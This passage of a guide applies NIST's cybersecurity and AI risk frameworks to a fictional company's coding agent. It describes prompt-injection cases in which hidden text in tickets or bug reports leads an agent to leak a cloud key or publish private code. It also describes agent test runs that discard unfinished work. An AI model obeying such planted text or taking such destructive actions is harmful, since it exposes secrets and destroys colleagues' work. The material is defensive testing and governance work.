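Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute and found that the most common request was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups took this position. Boston Consulting Group said the focus has to change, because security used to depend on what a model could generate and now depends on what the system may execute. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, because they don't accept a model's refusal as a control.

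Broad agreement among these commenters is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them sell products based on the existing frameworks and would have to rebuild them for a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once courts, insurers and government buyers start to rely on it, and that the company whose design NIST adopts would gain a lasting advantage. The commenters may still be right, and two outcomes in the fictional company's profile provide a test of their view.

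### Authorised software that follows hostile text

Suppose the company reaches its target for PR.PS-05, so that only approved programs run on its laptops and agents load skills and MCP servers only from an internal catalogue. An assessor tries to install an unlisted skill, fails, and marks the outcome as achieved.

The ticket attack from the timed exercise would still work, because the hidden text needs only the approved agent, its shell and an approved download tool. No unauthorised software would run, so the company would have achieved PR.PS-05 even though the attacker had obtained the cloud key.

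This gap exists because the outcome concerns programs, while the attack is text. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) told NIST that an attacker needs no access to the target's systems because an email or document is enough. The company can extend its rules from programs to skills, as it did here, but not to every ticket, since reading tickets is part of the agent's job.

The principle behind PR.PS-05 is still sound, because without it the company would have no protection from the malicious skills on ClawHub. But meeting that outcome doesn't show that an agent is safe from hostile instructions. Protection against those has to come from other parts of the framework, such as narrower credentials under PR.AA-05. To test these protections, the assessor can put a dummy key on a test laptop and run the commands that the hidden text requested. If the key reaches an outside address,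 the company has a gap in its protection, however well it blocks unauthorised software.

### Permissions that are each justified

PR.AA-05 can fail more simply when an agent uses its developer's logged-in session. A quarterly access review will then list the developer, whose permissions suit the job, but not the agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that current practices in AI frequently violate basic security principles, so this failure is probably common.

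Giving the agent its own identity solves that problem but leaves a harder one. Suppose the company's agent fixes bugs in an open-source product that shares some code with a private one. It has three permissions:

- It can read public bug reports, because they describe the bugs.
- It can read private code, because some fixes depend on it.
- It can publish proposed changes, because that is how it delivers a fix.

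Together, the three permissions complete the lethal trifecta, as they did in GitHub's MCP server, so a hostile bug report could lead the agent to publish private code. Yet a reviewer who goes through the list will find a good reason for each permission, and the company appears to have achieved least privilege. It has defined the permissions in a policy, enforces them and reviews them every quarter, and it can't remove any of them without stopping the work.

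Access reviews usually consider one permission at a time. That works reasonably well for people, because an employee who reads a strange request in a bug report is unlikely to publish the company's code. A review of an agent's access has to consider what its permissions allow together, and whether the agent reads text from strangers while it has them.

The company could keep public reports away from the agent and have a developer read each one and give the agent only a short description of the bug. This would take the developer a few minutes per bug, and some hostile instructions could still get through if the developer copied the text without reading it carefully. Alternatively, the company could let the agent read the reports and require a person to approve anything it publishes.

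Least privilege still holds in this test if reviewers change how they apply it, which supports the commenters' view. A list of approved permissions shows that the company has a process, but an assessor should mark the PR.AA-05 outcome as achieved only after someone has tried and failed to move a dummy private file into a public repository using the agent's own credentials.

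## Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

A coding agent can meet every target in a CSF profile and still cause harm. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how a billing system rounds prices. The agent edits the right file with its own credentials, and the change passes the automated tests, but some customers now pay a few cents too much on every invoice. The company's security controls have no break-in to stop. As MeriTalk notes in its report on NIST's incident plans, a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

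NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers this kind of harm as well as attacks. It deals with what an AI system is for, whom it affects, how people oversee it, how reliably it works and who is accountable for the results.

### The current version and its profiles

Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still current. NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but hasn't given a date. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST explains in its introduction to the framework. Those topics matter little for a coding agent, but the revision could renumber the outcomes, so a company should record the wording of each outcome beside its code.

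An AI RMF profile applies the framework to a particular setting or use. The voluntary generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, describes risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. NIST issued it in July 2024 under an executive order by President Biden, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST still lists the profile. A company can use it for risks from the model but shouldn't expect detailed advice on what an agent may do on a laptop, because the profile came out nine months before OpenAI released Codex as a command-line program.

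NIST has no AI RMF profile for agents. Its newest profile project, which reached the concept stage in April 2026, is for critical infrastructure operators.

### One coding agent for the whole company

The fictional software company from the CSF profile has 500 developers and 300 other employees. A director proposes giving all 800 the same coding agent, so that support and finance staff can use it to search files and write small scripts.

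The framework has four functions. Govern sets responsibilities and limits, Map establishes how people will use the system and whom it could affect, Measure tests it, and Manage covers the decision to use it and what happens afterwards. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions are not a checklist and need no fixed order, though most users would start with Govern and then Map. For the coding agent, the work could look like this:

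| Function | Decision | Responsible person | Document | Sign that it was done only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Who can refuse the agent, and how much risk is acceptable | Chief technology officer | Approval policy with risk limits | The company announced a launch date before setting the limits |
| Map | Who may use the agent, and for which jobs | Head of engineering | Statement of intended use | The statement rules nothing out |
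| Measure | Whether the agent stays within the limits | A test lead from outside the rollout team | Test plan and full results | The vendor chose the tasks, or no result could have delayed the launch |
| Manage | Whether to launch, restrict or withdraw the agent | Chief technology officer | Signed decision, remaining risks and withdrawal plan | Nobody has ever practised switching the agent off |

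### Setting limits and defining the job

Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, so the chief technology officer signs the policy. The policy sets the pass marks before testing starts, because a team that has already seen the results could choose marks that the agent meets. Govern 1.7 covers retiring a system safely, so if the company stops using the agent, it removes the agent's tokens, transcripts, memory and scheduled jobs from every laptop.

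Map 3.4 concerns whether the people who operate a system are proficient with it. The head of engineering shows 20 support and finance employees ten commands that the agent might propose, two of which would delete files the task needs. Fourteen employees approve at least one of the destructive commands. The company therefore limits the agent to its developers for now and looks for a product without shell access for everyone else. A security review might not have led to that decision, because the agent's permissions would have been equally narrow on all 800 laptops.

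The statement of intended use allows bug fixes, tests and documentation. It rules out work on production databases and any change to the login system. It also lists the people affected, including customers, the engineers on call at night and the colleagues who review the agent's code.

Map 3.5 requires the company to define, assess and document how people will oversee the system. A sentence such as "a developer reviews all changes" defines the process but doesn't assess it. Suppose 40 reviewers can each read five changes carefully in a day, for a total of 200. If the agent raises the number of changes to 300 a day, each reviewer has to handle 7.5 and has a third less time for each. Unless the company adds reviewers or limits how many changes the agent proposes, it can't claim the same level of oversight as before.

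The oversight document must also specify which actions the agent takes before anyone reviews them. A reviewer can reject a bad code change before it reaches customers, but can't undo a command that has already deleted a colleague's files.

### The test plan

Measure 2.3 requires evidence from conditions similar to real use. The testers therefore set up laptops with the same sandbox, tools and settings that the developers will have, but with dummy data and decoy keys. They run four tests:

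| Test | What the testers run | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 200 bug reports, chosen at random from those developers closed last year | The fix fails hidden checks, or an experienced reviewer rejects it | At least 140 fixed |
| Hostile content | 300 different planted instructions in tickets, web pages and software packages | A decoy key leaves the laptop, or the agent does other harm that the text requested | No failures |
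| Destructive mistakes | 300 ordinary requests, some of them vague, in projects with unfinished work | The agent deletes or changes something the request didn't cover | No failures |
| False refusals | 200 legitimate tasks that look risky, such as deleting an old test database | The agent refuses, or its automated check blocks the work | At most 10 failures |

The company needs the tests of task success and false refusals because an agent that refused every request would pass the other two.

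The testers compare the laptop's files before and after each run instead of relying on the agent's final message. Some of the runs that test for destructive mistakes begin with a restriction and continue long enough to trigger compaction, which seems to be how Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction. If the network proxy stops a decoy key from leaving, the testers record a blocked attempt. Many blocked attempts would show how much the company depends on the proxy.

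Measure 2.7 requires the company to evaluate and document security and resilience, but it doesn't list the attacks to try. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November with an index of attacks on agentic systems, which the testers can use to check that they have covered each type.

A sample of 200 bugs is large enough to measure common outcomes, but rare harms need more trials. If the agent fixes 140 of the 200, its true success rate is probably between 63% and 76%, a range narrow enough to decide whether the agent is worth having.

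### What 300 clean trials show

If each of the 300 planted instructions had an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that none would succeed is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so an agent that attackers could hijack 1% of the time would still pass about one test in 20.

Setting (1 − *p*)^300 equal to 5% gives *p* of about 0.99%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, meaning any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team believed before the test.

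A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% |

A 1% failure rate can still matter to a company that receives a lot of hostile text, but much lower rates are hard to demonstrate. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take one test laptop more than a year at two minutes per trial.

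The calculation also requires 300 independent trials. If the testers ran ten attacks 30 times each, and each attack either always worked or never did, they would have only ten independent results. If none of the ten attacks worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### Adaptive attacks and model updates

The 1% limit applies to attacks chosen at random from the kind tested, but an attacker looks for whichever attack works best. Suppose one hostile wording in 500 always succeeds against this agent. A random sample of 300 would miss it 55% of the time, and the company would see no successful attacks. An attacker who found that wording by practising on their own copy of the agent could then succeed every time.

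According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, CAISI saw a similar effect when it wrote new attacks for its hijacking tests, and concluded that evaluations need to anticipate weaknesses that are still unknown.

The company therefore gives two skilled testers a week to break the agent, letting them change their attacks after each failed attempt. Their attempts aren't independent, so they don't count toward the 300 in the larger test. If the testers get a decoy key out, the company treats the agent as having failed, regardless of the larger test's result. If they don't, the company has learned only that two people couldn't do it in a week, so it still needs limits outside the model.

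An update can also make the result obsolete, since the 300 trials provide little evidence about a model the testers never ran. The new model may be safer overall but have a weakness the old one lacked.

### The release threshold and the retest rule

The agent has to meet all four pass marks and survive the week of adaptive testing. The pass mark of zero failures is strict, because an agent that makes a destructive mistake in only one run in 1,000 would still fail a 300-run test about 26% of the time. Its supporters may then want to blame bad luck and rerun the test.

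Repeating the test until the agent passes would defeat its purpose. With a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one clean result in five attempts is about 22%, compared with 4.9% for a single attempt. The company therefore adopts this rule:

- **After a failure,** the team has to change the agent or its limits before retesting, and the retest has to use new tasks.
- **After a major change,** such as a new model, a new type of tool, a broader credential or a looser sandbox, the team repeats the full test.
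- **After a minor update,** it runs 60 trials each for hostile content and destructive mistakes. Clean results rule out only rates above about 5%, so this check can find a serious new fault but can't replace the full test.
- **After six months,** it repeats the full test even if nothing appears to have changed.

The rule works only if the company knows when the model changes. The company should pin the model version where the vendor allows it, and the contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes. If the vendor offers neither, the team can run the same small set of tasks every week and investigate any sudden change in the results.

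In the fictional test, the agent fixes 151 of the 200 bugs, wrongly refuses seven tasks and resists all 300 planted instructions. The skilled testers also fail to extract a key. But the agent makes two destructive mistakes, both times discarding unfinished work after a request to "tidy up" a project, so the company doesn't release it.

The team changes the runtime to block the Git commands that caused the losses. The agent then completes 300 new runs without losing anything. Because the block could interfere with legitimate work, the team repeats the false-refusal test with new tasks. Failures rise to nine, which is still within the limit.

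### Launching the agent and being able to withdraw it

The company can still decide not to launch the agent after it passes the tests. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the framework's online Playbook, recommends weighing a system's risks against its benefits and considering alternatives that don't use AI. If the agent saves time mostly by updating old software packages, for example, a simple script might do that job with less risk.

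The chief technology officer approves the agent for 50 developers for a month, then for all 500 if the reviewers keep up. The signed decision lists the remaining risks, including a hijack rate that could be as high as 1% even for ordinary attacks. It also names the person who will retest the agent, because retesting is likely to lapse at the first busy release if nobody is responsible for it.

Manage 2.4, as reproduced in Ankura's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, requires working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This covers agents whose performance has declined as well as those involved in an incident. According to EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Playbook extends the idea to parts of a system, so the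 company could turn off one faulty MCP server and leave the rest running.

The company checks 50 of the agent's accepted changes each month. If developers have had to reverse more than five, the engineering manager on duty can suspend the agent without asking the chief technology officer, who must approve any restart. The National Law Review reports that the October incident practices also call for leadership's approval before a restart.

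To test the arrangement, the company switches the agent off on 20 laptops for a working day. The agent stops within minutes, but one team can't publish its software because no employee knows the steps the agent follows. The off switch works, but the company would be reluctant to use it, so it has that team write down the steps and publish one release a month by hand.

### Whether the framework is too general for agents

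NIST published the framework before employees had agents running commands on their laptops, and much of its wording suits a system that gives a person an answer. Map 2.2, for example, covers how people will use and oversee a system's "output", but an agent's output may be an action it has already taken, such as a deletion. The framework also sets no passing thresholds, so a company could try ten old attacks, record the results and claim to have achieved Measure 2.7, which covers evaluating and documenting security and resilience.

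Defenders of the AI RMF usually say that it is meant to be general, and that profiles and control overlays supply the details. NIST says the AI RMF can be used alongside its general risk framework for information systems, because the security of AI systems is closely tied to that of the systems they run on. Under this approach, a company would evaluate security as part of the AI RMF and take the specific controls from an overlay.

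For agents, most of that detail doesn't exist yet. The Technology Policy Institute lists an agent-specific profile or overlay among the most frequent requests in the comments to NIST. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in May list a planned overlay for agentic AI as IR 8605D, but NIST hasn't published the overlay's text.

An overlay would also solve only part of the problem. It could specify how to restrict an agent's credentials, but the company would probably still have to work out for itself how many bugs a coding agent has to fix and how many code changes a reviewer can read in a day.

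The criticism is therefore strongest for Measure, where a company needs numbers and the framework provides none. It is weaker for Govern and Map, because a company has to decide who can refuse a system and what the system is for, whether or not the system is an agent. At the fictional company, those decisions kept a shell off 300 laptops.

### One register for both frameworks

The AI RMF and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) overlap enough that separate assessments would waste time. Govern 1.6 in the AI RMF and ID.AM-02 in the CSF both call for an inventory, and the same list of agents can satisfy both. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft profile already brings the frameworks together by applying the CSF's structure to AI-specific risks.

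The company can therefore keep one threat register and add a column for each framework:

| Threat | People affected | CSF | AI RMF | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a ticket leads the agent to leak a key | Customers whose data the key opens | PR.AA-05 | Measure 2.7 | Hostile-content test | Identity team |
| The agent deletes unfinished work | Developers | PR.DS-11 | Measure 2.6 | Destructive-mistake test and monthly restore test | IT operations |
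| A new model is less safe than the one the company tested | Developers and customers | ID.RA-07 | Manage 3.1 | Retest results | Test lead |
| Staff can't stop the agent quickly | Anyone the agent is harming | RS.MI-01 | Manage 2.4 | Timed exercise | Incident lead |
| A billing fix overcharges customers | Customers | None | Measure 2.5 | Task-success test and monthly check of accepted changes | Head of engineering |
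| Reviewers get more code than they can read | Reviewers and customers | None | Map 3.5 | Time spent on each review | Head of engineering |

The security team maintains the CSF column and the head of engineering maintains the AI RMF column, but each threat has one rating, one owner and one set of evidence. If an auditor asks about PR.DS-11 and a customer asks about Measure 2.6, both get the same test results. A security team working alone would be most likely to leave out the two threats with no close match in the CSF.

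A single register also prevents double counting. If the security team and an AI committee each listed the same possible $30,000 loss from deleted work, the board might see a risk of $60,000. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced a draft guide on 22 October, supports combining risk information from cybersecurity, privacy, super intelligence and other fields, and expressing it so that executives can compare it with other business risks. The draft guide, Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), uses technology risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

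The company can describe each threat to the board in terms of money, disruption or damage to its reputation. The billing error may then rank above the leaked key. An overcharge of three cents on each of two million invoices comes to $60,000 in refunds, plus the cost of finding and correcting the errors, and it would not have triggered a security alert.
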